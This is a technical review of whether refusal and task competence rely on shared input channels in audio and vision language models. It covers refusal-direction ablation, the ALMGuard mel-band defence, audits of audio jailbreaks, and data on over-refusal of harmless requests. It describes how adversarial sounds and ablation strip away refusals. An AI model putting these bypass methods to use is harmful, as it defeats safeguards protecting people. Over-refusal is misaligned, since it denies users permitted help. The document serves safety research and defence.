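# Do safety-relevant and task-relevant features share input channels in multimodal models?

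## What the question asks and how multimodal models take in sound, images and text

A multimodal model is a neural network that accepts more than one kind of input, or modality, usually text together with images or sound, and replies in text or speech. Developers train these models to do useful tasks, such as transcribing a recording or answering a question about a photograph, and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Both behaviours start from the same input, so a recording can contain both the words the model needs for its task and whatever makes it refuse.

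The question is whether the same frequency bands, image regions and words drive both refusal and competence, and whether the two share features or use separate ones deeper inside the model. The answer matters to developers who want to make refusals more reliable by acting on a part of the input that transcription does not need. It also matters to engineers who filter or compress audio and want to know whether this makes the model less likely to refuse.

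### From a recording and a photograph to one sequence of vectors

Most current multimodal models have three parts. An encoder reads the sound or picture, and a projector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size expected by the third part, a language model called the backbone. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists these parts for audio, and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) uses the same division for images.

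The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes how the model would process a five-second recording of someone asking for help getting into a neighbour's email account. The model resamples the sound to 16,000 measurements per second, which makes 80,000 numbers. Every 10 milliseconds, it computes the energy over a 25-millisecond window in each of 128 mel bands, which are frequency bands spaced roughly to match human hearing. This produces a grid of 128 bands by about 500 time steps. Convolution layers shrink the grid and attention layers process it into some 31 vectors, each representing about 160 milliseconds of sound. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the report on another laboratory's model, gives the same 128 bands, window and step, followed by a two-layer projector.

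Mel bands are therefore separate only at the start of this path. Each vector that reaches the backbone mixes all 128 bands, so band 40, for example, has no direct counterpart there.

A user might send a photograph of a stranger's bank card and ask how to spend from it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), also by the Qwen Team, describes a vision encoder that turns the image into features for small patches, and a projector that compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts from images, calculates that an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the backbone. Visual tokens preserve position better than audio tokens preserve frequency, because each visual token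 still corresponds to a place in the picture. But attention inside the encoder lets patches exchange information, so a token for the table beside the card may also carry information about the card.

Text goes through the fewest steps before it reaches the backbone. A tokenizer splits it into words or pieces of words, and each piece becomes a vector. The backbone then processes the text, image and sound vectors as one sequence.

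The order in which developers train these parts matters for refusal. The Qwen Team built Qwen3-VL on finished Qwen3 language models. It first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and backbone frozen, and then trained the full model. For Qwen3.5-Omni, it froze the language model while training the audio and vision parts to work with it. It later trained the model to answer spoken queries as it answers the same queries in text, because spoken queries were getting worse answers. D'Incà and colleagues observe that refusal, too, typically comes from the text backbone, and that multimodal models get little safety training of their own because unsafe images paired with text are much harder to collect than unsafe text.

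The refusal behavior a model inherits does not fully carry over to requests with images. *MMAligner* (2026) found that the average refusal rate of four open models fell by 31.61% when unsafe text-only requests were put into an equivalent form with an image. Less clearly expressed harmful intent is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because two other models, acting as judges, found the same intent in both versions for 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs.

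### Refusal, competence and input channels

Refusal here means a model declines to answer because it treats the request as harmful. Researchers detect it by matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or by having a second model label each reply. An ideal model would refuse every unsafe request and no safe ones. Refusing a safe request is called over-refusal. Task competence is how well the model does harmless work. For speech, the usual measure is the word error rate, the share of words transcribed wrongly. The Qwen Team reports a rate of 1.11% for its larger Qwen3.5-Omni model on a standard set of clean recordings. For images, the usual measure is accuracy on question-answering tests.

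An input channel is any part of the input that an experimenter can change on its own: a mel band, an image region, a word, or a whole modality. The sensitivity of a behaviour to a channel is how much a loss changes when the channel changes slightly. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, a defence for audio models, compute it for each mel band $f$ by averaging the size of the gradient over the $T$ time steps:

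$$g_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{f,t}}\right|$$

The 128 values form a safety profile if $L$ is a loss that is low when the model gives a safe reply, and a task profile if $L$ is a transcription loss. Much of the debate about audio concerns how similar the two profiles are.

"Drives refusal" has two meanings that a single refusal rate cannot tell apart. A channel may help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may make the model readier to refuse anything at all. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, separate them with signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ the share of harmless ones refused, and $z$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Then

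$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

where $d'$ measures discrimination and $c$ is the threshold, lower when the model refuses more. With text alone, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful and 40.0% of harmless requests. After Zhang and colleagues attached a plain white image, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%. Judged by harmful requests alone, the model looks safer. By the formulas, $c$ fell from about −0.52 to −1.25 and $d'$ also fell, from about 1.54 to 1.21: the model refused more and discriminated worse.

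### The refusal direction

Between input and output, a model's state at each token and layer is a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one line through that space governs much of refusal in text models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, they took the difference of the two means:

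$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation over harmful instructions and $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ is the mean over harmless ones. This gives one candidate per layer and position, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on held-out instructions.

They then intervened in two ways. Steering, which adds $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations, made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the benefits of yoga. Ablation removes the component of each activation $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{r}$, giving $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}$, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one. This sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. The pattern held in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. The result matters for the question of overlap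 because other capabilities changed little.

A difference of means picks up anything that differs systematically between the two sets of prompts, including phrasing. In multimodal models it can also pick up the mere presence of an image, as D'Incà and colleagues found. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. "The" refusal direction is therefore best understood as a direction that can be used to control refusal, possibly one of several.

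### Input, activations, and neurons or weights

Safety-relevant and task-relevant features can overlap at the input, in the activations, or in the neurons and weights, and a finding at one of these levels transfers poorly to the others.

In the recording about the email account, transcription needs the word "email" and refusal presumably does too, so they share input channels. Yet the backbone may use that word in two computations that end in different directions, one for what the speaker wants and another for whether to decline. Two behaviours can therefore share inputs and still be completely separate inside the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a case of this kind in the text model OLMo-3, where refusal and moral judgement both depended on the words of the prompt but only refusal depended on the refusal direction. Ablating that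 direction lowered the refusal rate on the test prompts from 0.25 to 0.00, while the score for moral judgement stayed nearly level, at 0.73 against 0.75.

The reverse inference is somewhat safer. If changing one band alters refusal but leaves the transcript unchanged, the activations must have changed in some way that does not affect the transcript. This does not show where the change occurred or that refusal has its own neurons.

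Two features can have separate directions and still share neurons. Consider a toy layer with two neurons, where refusal lies along (1, 1) and a task along (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, so an experimenter can ablate either without affecting the other. But both directions use both neurons, so switching off one neuron damages both refusal and the task. A study of directions and a study of neurons could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be right. Arditi and colleagues showed that one can also ablate a direction by editing the model's weights, with the same effect as ablating it in the activations. In that case, the activation result and the weight result should count as one finding.

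Testing a single site in an audio model can mislead. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured the refusal margin, which is how far a model's first output token leans towards refusing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, blanking the whole output of the audio encoder lowered this margin by 4.7, which shows that the model was using the sound. Ablating the harmful-versus-harmless direction they had fitted at the projector lowered it by only 0.013. This second result covers only the directions tested at the projector, so it does not show that the audio pathway has no part in refusal.

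### Measuring overlap, and why removal is the better test

The simplest comparison of two sensitivity profiles is a rank correlation. Rank the $N$ channels by sensitivity for refusal and again for the task, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of channel $i$, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation includes every channel, even the many that hardly matter to either behaviour and whose order may be noise.

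The alternative is to take the top $m$ channels from each list and count how many appear on both. This count should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is $m^2/N$ for two random sets of $m$ channels out of $N$. Two random sets of 48 mel bands out of 128 share 18 on average, and chance commonly produces anything from about 13 to 23, so an overlap of 20 is not evidence of either sharing or separation. The true range is probably wider, because neighbouring bands tend to have similar sensitivities and the selected bands therefore come in clumps that overlap or miss each other as groups. A fairer baseline slides one whole profile along the other, which keeps the average at 18 and the clumps intact.

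Studies of neurons usually report the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If each set is a fraction $p$ of all the items, the index expected by chance is roughly $p/(2-p)$. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024) compared the top 5% of neurons for safety and for utility in a Llama 2 chat model, where chance is about 0.03. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) used the top 10% in a vision-language model (chance 0.05), and *LED-Merging* (2025) used the top 20% in Llama 3 models (chance 0.11). Because the chance levels differ, the raw indices from the three papers are not comparable.

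Overlap scores have a practical upper limit as well as a lower one. *NeST* (2026) identified safety neurons repeatedly with the same method and got an average Jaccard index of 76.8% across random seeds and 90.2% across datasets. If safety sets from different seeds overlap by only about 77%, then a 60% overlap between safety and task sets is much closer to a full match than it looks.

Even a well-calibrated measure of overlap only compares lists of components. A stronger test removes a component and measures both behaviours. Suppose an experimenter deletes a set of frequency bands, and the model then refuses fewer harmful recordings while its word error rate stays the same. Mishearing can't explain the drop in refusals, because the model still transcribes correctly, so refusal depended on something in those bands that transcription did not need. A drop in refusals alone would not support that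 conclusion, because the model might have failed to make out the requests.

Rankings can fail this test. Wei and colleagues found that removing the regions with the highest safety scores also damaged utility, so a high score did not mean that a region served only safety. Reading information out of a layer can't replace the test either. Foo and Lee could tell harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, but ablating the direction there moved the refusal margin by only 0.10, compared with 7.10 at layer 16. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can be close to zero for a channel whose complete loss would matter a great deal.

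Removing bands has its own weaknesses. It produces sound unlike anything in training, so the experimenter needs a control that deletes the same number of bands at random. It can also miss a real dependence if other bands or later layers make up for the loss. The most convincing result would be one removal that impairs refusal but not the task, and another that impairs the task but not refusal, because one behaviour being more fragile could not explain both.

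### Shared, separate or partly separate

The best argument that the features are shared is that a model must understand a request to refuse it for its meaning. "How do I shoot a portrait at night?" and "How do I shoot a neighbour at night?" differ by one word, and a model that answers the first and refuses the second must recognise that word. In speech, the sounds that distinguish "portrait" from "neighbour" are the same ones the model needs for transcription. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) makes the same point about parameters, arguing that understanding a harmful query takes both safety awareness and general capability. On this view, complete separation is unlikely. However, the argument implies only that refusal needs the channels that carry meaning, and other channels, such as tone of voice, could still affect refusal alone.

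It also assumes that models refuse because of what a request means, and there is good evidence that they often do not. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined VLGuard, a dataset for teaching vision-language models to refuse. Questions beginning with "Share" appeared only in its unsafe examples, while more than 80% of the safe ones began with "What". Models trained on it refused harmless questions merely because they began with "Share".

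The blank-image experiment supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues tested 22 model settings, and an image with no content clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of them, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. In all 14 settings where refusal of both harmful and harmless requests clearly changed, it changed in the same direction for both. Filler text of the same length as the image mostly had a much smaller or an opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues take this to refute Li and colleagues' August 2026 conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the text and not on the image. The results do refute the idea that the image is irrelevant. But refusal still depends primarily on the text's meaning, or at least its wording, because in all 22 settings the gap in refusal between harmful and harmless text requests is larger than the change the blank image made to either group.

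Superficial cues also do not by themselves show that safety-relevant and task-relevant features use separate channels. A model needs the word "Share", for example, to follow the question. The blank image is a better candidate for a channel that affects only refusal, since the request never mentions it, but Zhang and colleagues measured refusals, not answer quality.

The strongest evidence for separate channels is a working defence. Jin and colleagues protected audio models by altering the sound only in mel bands that scored high for safety relative to transcription. Across four models, the average success rate of attacks fell to 4.6%, while performance on harmless benchmarks stayed comparable. Something in those bands influences refusal, but controlled experiments are needed to show whether the choice of bands is responsible for the result.

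In partial separation, some channels or components affect refusal much more than competence, but the two sets overlap. This pattern fits a model that first processes what a request means and then determines, through a narrower pathway, whether to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs of this sequence in text models. Steering along a harmfulness direction, taken at the end of the user's instruction, changed the model's answer when it was asked whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the refusal direction produced refusals but generally did not change that answer. A model could also represent a request as harmless internally and still refuse it.

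Reblitz-Richardson's findings on when these features form could explain the split. In OLMo-3, the representation of moral content formed during pretraining. The refusal direction came largely from later training and had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest forerunner in the base model. A causal test showed that refusal in OLMo-3 depended on a narrow signal of harm and made little use of the wider moral content. That test covered only one model, however, and the same kind of test on Llama showed refusal drawing broadly on moral content. How separate refusal is from moral content may differ between model families.

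## Gradient measurements on audio frequency bands

Jin and colleagues presented ALMGuard at NeurIPS 2025. The defence relies on the claim that some mel bands matter a good deal for safety and little for understanding speech. The claim is based on gradients, and how the method turns them into a list of bands affects how much the list can prove.

### From two losses to 48 bands

The method needs two numbers for each band, one for safety and one for transcription, and each number starts from a loss. For safety, Jin and colleagues fixed a single target reply, "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request," and measured how unlikely the audio model was to give it. Let $M(x)$ be the grid of mel bands by time steps for a recording $x$, let $\delta$ be a change added to that grid, and let $y_1,\dots,y_N$ be the tokens of the reply. Then

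$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P\left(y_j \mid M(x)+\delta,\; y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}\right)$$

The recordings were 50 spoken harmful requests, in versions that three known attacks had produced.

This loss captures only a narrow part of safety, because it rewards one stock sentence on harmful recordings and includes no harmless recordings that the model should answer. A band can therefore score high just because changing it lowers the refusal threshold. The first words of the sentence probably dominate the loss as well. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training in language models can act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Once a model has produced "I'm sorry", the rest of the refusal is likely to follow regardless of what the audio contains.

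The transcription loss has the same form, with the correct transcript in place of the refusal. However, its probabilities come from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, rather than the audio model under test. This is a reasonable shortcut because many audio models use Whisper's encoder, but the loss shows which bands Whisper needs, not necessarily which ones the tested model needs.

For each band $f$, the researchers averaged the absolute gradient of each loss over time, as in the sensitivity formula given earlier, and then over the training recordings. They divided one average by the other:

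$$s_f = \frac{g^{\text{safe}}_f}{g^{\text{ASR}}_f + \kappa}$$

ASR stands for automatic speech recognition, and $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mask $m$ is 1 for the 48 highest-scoring bands out of 128 and 0 for the others.

The last step is the protection itself. The researchers trained a single 30-second pattern $\delta$ to make the refusal sentence as likely as possible across the training recordings, with changes allowed only in the chosen bands and never larger than 0.5 at any point of the grid:

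$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{\text{safe}}\big(M(x) + m \odot \delta\big)\right] \quad\text{with}\quad |m \odot \delta| \le 0.5$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the other 80 bands stay the same. The model's weights do not change. The developer adds the same pattern to every incoming recording, harmful or not, so any damage to ordinary speech affects every user.

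### The mask test and the band-count sweep

To test whether the mask helped, Jin and colleagues ran Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, with no defence, with the pattern applied to all 128 bands, and with the pattern applied only to the 48. They measured word error rate on 500 clips of English read aloud. Another language model rated the quality of the replies to 800 spoken tasks from 1 to 10.

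| Setting | Word error rate | Response quality | Average success of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.85% | 6.25 | 70.7% |
| All 128 bands altered | 26.85% | 5.08 | 14.4% |
| 48 chosen bands altered | 8.70% | 5.69 | 16.6% |

Altering every band added 20 points to the word error rate. Using the mask avoided about 18 of those points and reduced protection by only 2.2 points. The researchers ran each setting once, so the 2.2-point difference could easily be noise, but the difference in word errors is too large to be noise.

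In a separate test against one of the three attacks, an even smaller mask that altered only 16 bands reduced the attack's success from 80.8% to 12.5%, with a word error rate of 7.61%. Altering all 128 bands reduced it to 12.7%, so the 112 lowest-ranked bands added no measurable protection against that attack.

The results are less clear-cut when the number of altered bands varies. The researchers altered 0, 16, 48, 96 or 128 bands and tested an attack that rewords the request but leaves the sound alone. Protection and transcription errors both rose at every step. The attack succeeded 45.0% of the time with no defence, 34.9% with 48 bands altered and 27.5% with all 128. The first 48 bands therefore provided 10.1 of the 17.5 points of protection while adding 1.85 of the 20 points of word errors. The other 80 bands provided the remaining 7.4 points of protection and added about 18 points of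 word errors.

If refusal and transcription used entirely separate bands, protection should level off once the mask includes all the safety bands, and errors should begin to climb only after that. Protection did not level off, because low-ranked bands still contributed to it, which fits partial separation better than complete separation. The late jump in errors may not show that the ranking put the harmless bands first, because speech is redundant and a recogniser can often still work until most of the spectrum is disturbed. Adding bands in random order might well produce a late jump too.

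Before they settled on a mask, Jin and colleagues tried adding the transcription loss to the training objective to penalise patterns that garbled speech, as the appendix describes. With all 128 bands, the penalty lowered the word error rate only from 26.85% to 24.73%. With the 16-band mask, it made no useful difference (7.68% against 7.61%). The penalty may have had too little weight, or Whisper's loss on these training recordings may be a poor guide to the errors Qwen2-Audio makes on ordinary speech. The same loss is the denominator of the ratio, so if it is a poor guide, the mask may work more because it contains few bands than because of which bands it contains.

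### The ratio names a best set for any two profiles

Ranking by a ratio yields a top 48 for every pair of profiles, even a pair that nearly coincide. Take eight bands with these sensitivities:

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Task | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ratio | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

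The safety and task sensitivity profiles have a correlation of about 0.97, which suggests that safety and the task depend on the same bands. Ranking the bands by their ratio of safety to task sensitivity puts band 6 first and band 3 second. A mask of those two bands contains 9 of the 36 units of safety sensitivity, or a quarter, which is what two bands picked at random would contain on average. It contains 7 of the 35 units of task sensitivity, or a fifth. Choosing by ratio gains very little here, and the mask leaves out bands 1 and 2, which matter most for safety.

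Jin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring bands tend to be the same across recordings. This makes the mask unlikely to be noise, but it is not evidence of separation. In the example, bands 6 and 3 would score highest on every recording as long as the two profiles stayed the same.

It would help to know the correlation between the profiles and the share of each kind of sensitivity that falls inside the mask, but the paper reports neither. On average, 48 bands chosen at random from the 128 would contain 37.5% of each kind. The paper does plot the profiles, and notes that most bands have little effect on either loss.

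Another weakness of the ratio is that it can be large when both sensitivities are small. A band with a safety sensitivity of 0.02 and a transcription sensitivity of 0.001 scores 20, while a band with sensitivities of 5 and 1 scores only 5, even though changing the second band affects safety 250 times as much. If most bands have little effect on either measure, some of the 48 may have been selected because they are irrelevant to Whisper. Including them in the mask would do no harm, but they would not be "safety bands" in any useful sense.

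The ratio can also miss a real separation, because averaging absolute values discards the gradient's sign and timing. Suppose a band has two time steps, with a safety gradient of (1, 1) and a transcription gradient of (1, −1). Both have a mean absolute value of 1, so the profiles match at this band. But a small, equal increase at both steps changes the safety loss and, to a first approximation, leaves the transcription loss unchanged. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-neuron layer described earlier. Two behaviours can therefore depend on the same band but respond to different changes in it. Comparing the directions of the two gradients within each band, for example by cosine similarity, would detect this, but the mask-building step uses only their sizes.

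### Would 48 random bands have done as well?

The mask test compares a pattern that alters 48 chosen bands with one that alters all 128, so it changes both which bands are altered and how many. Separating the two effects requires a run with 48 randomly chosen bands, preferably several. Jin and colleagues report no such run in the main text or the appendices.

Their own theoretical argument for why the mask protects ordinary speech would apply almost as well to a random one. It bounds the change in the model's loss on harmless tasks. A pattern that alters $k$ bands over $T$ time steps by at most $\epsilon$ has a total size of at most $kT\epsilon$. If the encoder's output moves by at most $L_{\text{enc}}$ per unit of input change, and the task loss by at most $G_{\max}$ per unit of change in that output, then

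$$|\Delta L| \le G_{\max}\, L_{\text{enc}}\, k\,T\,\epsilon$$

Reducing the number of bands from 128 to 48 lowers this bound to 37.5% of its former value, whichever 48 are chosen. The choice of bands can matter only through the two constants. The researchers argue that choosing bands with small transcription gradients should make the encoder more stable, but they do not measure the constants for different masks.

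The closest available figures come from *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026), an attack study that used a similar ratio. It found that the high-scoring bands differed between four models. On Qwen2-Audio, the word error rate was 13.72% when all 128 bands were altered, 4.12% with 48 random bands and 3.59% with 48 chosen bands. Altering fewer bands therefore accounts for 9.6 of the 10.1 percentage points saved, and choosing them well for about half a point. The proportions could be different for ALMGuard, whose pattern has the opposite purpose. Still, the result makes it quite likely that a random mask would also have preserved most of Qwen2-Audio's transcription.

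No one has settled whether random bands would have protected equally well. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, compared ALMGuard's released mask with matched random masks. The result was inconclusive, and the audit did not test the defence itself.

The two studies that ranked bands by ratio also differ on how general the rankings are. Jin and colleagues found strongly similar masks in all four of their models and suggested that the models share similar safety mechanisms. Only two of their models, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, appear in the other study, and the losses differ, so both findings may be correct. The similar masks may also come from the ratio's denominator, which hardly changes between models because Whisper supplies the transcription loss for all of them. A shared denominator can make the rankings similar even where the safety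 profiles differ. Comparing the safety profiles alone would show how much of the similarity remains.

On Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the four models, smaller sets of bands failed to protect against reworded requests, so the researchers altered all 128, and response quality fell from 7.26 to 6.02. The average attack success of 4.6% across four models, quoted earlier, therefore includes a model whose final defence did not use the mask to select bands. That figure also covers only one attack. Across all six attacks tested, the average fell from 41.6% to 14.6%. The four-model result is weaker evidence about particular mel bands than it first appears, and the comparison with and without a mask covers only Qwen2-Audio.

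### Transcription as a measure of competence

Jin and colleagues chose transcription as their measure of usefulness because it tests basic speech understanding, and a model that cannot make out the words can do little else with a spoken request. But their results on Qwen2-Audio suggest that transcription overstates how well the mask preserves usefulness. The mask avoided 91% of the damage that altering every band caused when measured by word errors, but only 52% (0.61 of the 1.17 points lost) when measured by response quality. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

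The researchers call the remaining loss of 0.56 points negligible. Random noise over the whole recording lowered the same model's score by about as much, to 5.65, compared with 5.69 with ALMGuard. LLaMA-Omni lost 0.27 points, while Lyra-Base gained 0.15 and also transcribed slightly better with the defence. A band that contributes little to recognising words may still help a model identify a speaker's mood or a background sound, and a transcription gradient would give such a band a low score for competence. A fairer denominator would combine several tasks, each with a loss computed on the audio model itself.

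A further problem with word error rate is that it counts refusals as transcription errors. If a model replies "I'm sorry" when asked to transcribe a sentence from a novel, nearly every word is scored as wrong, even if the model made out the sentence perfectly. Jin and colleagues suspect that this happened with one of the defences they used for comparison, a prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly, which raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate to 33.12%. They do not raise the same possibility for their own pattern, although they trained it to cause refusals. Some of the 26.85% error rate with all bands altered may therefore be over-refusal. In that case, the mask preserved transcription partly by weakening the push to refuse, and the test is weaker evidence about which bands carry speech. Counting refusals separately from misheard words would resolve this, using only the transcripts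 the researchers already have.

There is direct evidence that ALMGuard can cause over-refusal. In *AEGIS*, which presents a competing defence, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) retrained ALMGuard on their own data and tested it on Qwen2-Audio. Refusals of harmless spoken requests rose by 12 percentage points, from 36.8% to 48.8%, while the share of unsafe replies did not fall on any of their three benchmarks of harmful audio. Because they used a retrained version and different attacks, this does not overturn the original protection figures, but it suggests that the pattern can make a model more likely to refuse without making it better at recognising harm. A safety loss that includes no harmless recordings would not prevent this.

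### The safety shortcut hypothesis

Jin and colleagues propose an explanation for why a faint, wordless pattern of sound can make a model refuse. They suggest that trained audio models contain "safety shortcuts", which are sensitivities to the input that push the model towards safe replies when triggered. They distinguish these from the behaviour that safety training deliberately instils. On their account, the protective pattern triggers a shortcut that the model already had.

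The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers learn from any feature that predicts the right label, including faint patterns that mean nothing to people. A classifier that relies on such patterns can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still change its answer after an alteration too small to notice. Ilyas and colleagues traced this fragility to real regularities in the data, whereas earlier work had mostly treated it as a defect of the models. Jin and colleagues reason that if an acoustic pattern that means nothing to a listener is tied to refusal, a defender can use it on purpose.

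If the hypothesis is correct, the shortcut is an input feature that drives refusal without contributing to understanding, a separation that the argument from meaning makes unlikely. In their survey of audio models, Luo and colleagues treat the hypothesis as established, writing that the models "rely on specific Mel-frequency bins for safety judgments". Jin and colleagues themselves present it as an assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed.

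In its favour, a single pattern worked on many recordings, including ones not used in training. It also reduced the success rate of reworded requests on Qwen2-Audio from 45.0% to 34.9%, although these requests contained no tampered sound for the pattern to disrupt. Plain noise reduced the rate only to 40.4%.

Noise cannot be aimed at a shortcut, yet it protected two of the models about as well as ALMGuard did. Averaged over the three attacks used in training, noise cut attack success on Qwen2-Audio to 19.2%, compared with 16.6% for ALMGuard. On Lyra-Base, noise did better, at 7.3% against 11.1%. Much of the protection on those two models could therefore come from disrupting fragile attacks, with no shortcut involved. On LLaMA-Omni, however, noise left attack success at 48.5% and ALMGuard reduced it to 6.4%, so something about the trained pattern matters a great deal in that model.

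Even there, the result could occur without an existing shortcut. The researchers searched for a pattern that makes one sentence likely, and neural networks are sensitive enough that such a search often succeeds whatever the sentence. A useful control would train a second pattern, of the same size and in the same bands, to produce a neutral reply such as "The library opens at nine." If that were just as easy, the first pattern would be evidence of how steerable audio models are in general. If refusal were much easier to produce than the neutral reply, and easier in the 48 chosen bands than in 48 random ones, that would be strong evidence for a safety shortcut in those frequencies.

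## Removing audio frequency bands, with controls

A gradient measures the effect of a slight change to a band, so a direct test has to remove the band. In their October 2026 audit of Qwen2-Audio, Chen and colleagues removed bands from an adversarial sound but left the speech unchanged. The sound is a faint signal that an attack adds to a spoken request to make the model comply. The researchers wanted to know whether its effect comes from particular frequencies.

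### What the researchers removed and counted

One synthetic voice read aloud 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of such prompts. Qwen2-Audio complied with 0.8% of the plain recordings and 76.7% of those with the added sound.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. To check its judgments, one researcher labelled 120 replies to altered recordings without knowing which condition they came from. The judge missed 13 of the 99 replies the researcher counted as harmful and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 21. Correcting for these errors would raise the baseline to about 87%. The researchers had no comparable error rates for recordings with a band removed, so they left all the figures uncorrected.

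To remove a band, they used the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts a sound into short slices and splits each slice into frequencies. Let $x$ be the speech, $\delta$ the added sound, and $m_k$ a mask that is 0 inside band $k$ and 1 everywhere else. The model then received

$$\tilde{x}_k = x + \text{STFT}^{-1}\big(\text{STFT}(\delta)\odot m_k\big)$$

The speech $x$ stays intact in every condition, so missing speech cannot explain a change in the replies. The first experiment used eight bands of equal width on the mel scale, each much broader than one of the model's 128 mel bands.

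| Band removed from the added sound | Share of the added sound's energy | Success left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10.0% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 8.9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7.2% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10.1% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 10.5% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 14.6% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 14.7% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24.2% | 5% |

Removing the top frequency band cut the attack's success rate from 76.7% to 5.4%, and removing any other band cut it to 29% or less. The drop from removing the top band is therefore not enough to show that the attack works through the highest frequencies.

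### Energy share predicts the ranking

Mel bands get wider as frequency rises. The top band spans about 2,400 Hz and the bottom one 344 Hz, and the top band holds nearly a quarter of the added sound's energy. Ranking the eight bands by energy gives almost the same order as ranking them by the damage their removal does. Four bands differ by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is

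$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.95$$

The top band may therefore matter most simply because it is the largest piece.

Chen and colleagues also ranked the bands by gradient on 50 recordings, and this ranking matched the removal ranking even better, at 0.97. However, they summed the squared gradients within each band, so a wide band can score high because it contains more frequencies. If both rankings follow band size, they will match whether or not the frequencies themselves matter.

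Two further experiments divided the spectrum differently. Removing any one of eight bands of equal width in hertz left a success rate of 30% or less, and removing any one of eight bands of equal energy left between 7% and 16%. The spread from 7% to 16% is several times the sampling error, so the equal-energy bands are not equally important, but each was close to indispensable. Both experiments used a different judge from the first, Meta's Llama 3 8B, so small differences from the first experiment's results are hard to interpret.

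In a finer split into 16 equal-energy bands, removing the band from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz lowered success to 10%, the largest drop of the 16. Energy does not easily explain this result, since the band holds only 6.5% of the total, about half as much as each band in the eight-way split, yet removing it did comparable damage. The researchers had no random removals of matching size at this resolution, and they treat the result as unresolved.

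This band may stand out because of how the model encodes quiet frequencies, rather than because of any special connection to refusal. Speech is usually faint near 8,000 Hz, and Qwen2-Audio's input records energy on a logarithmic scale, so a small addition there can change the input more than the same addition to a loud vowel. A control that matched the change in the model's mel input, as well as the energy removed, would test this explanation.

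### The added sound depends on nearly all of its parts

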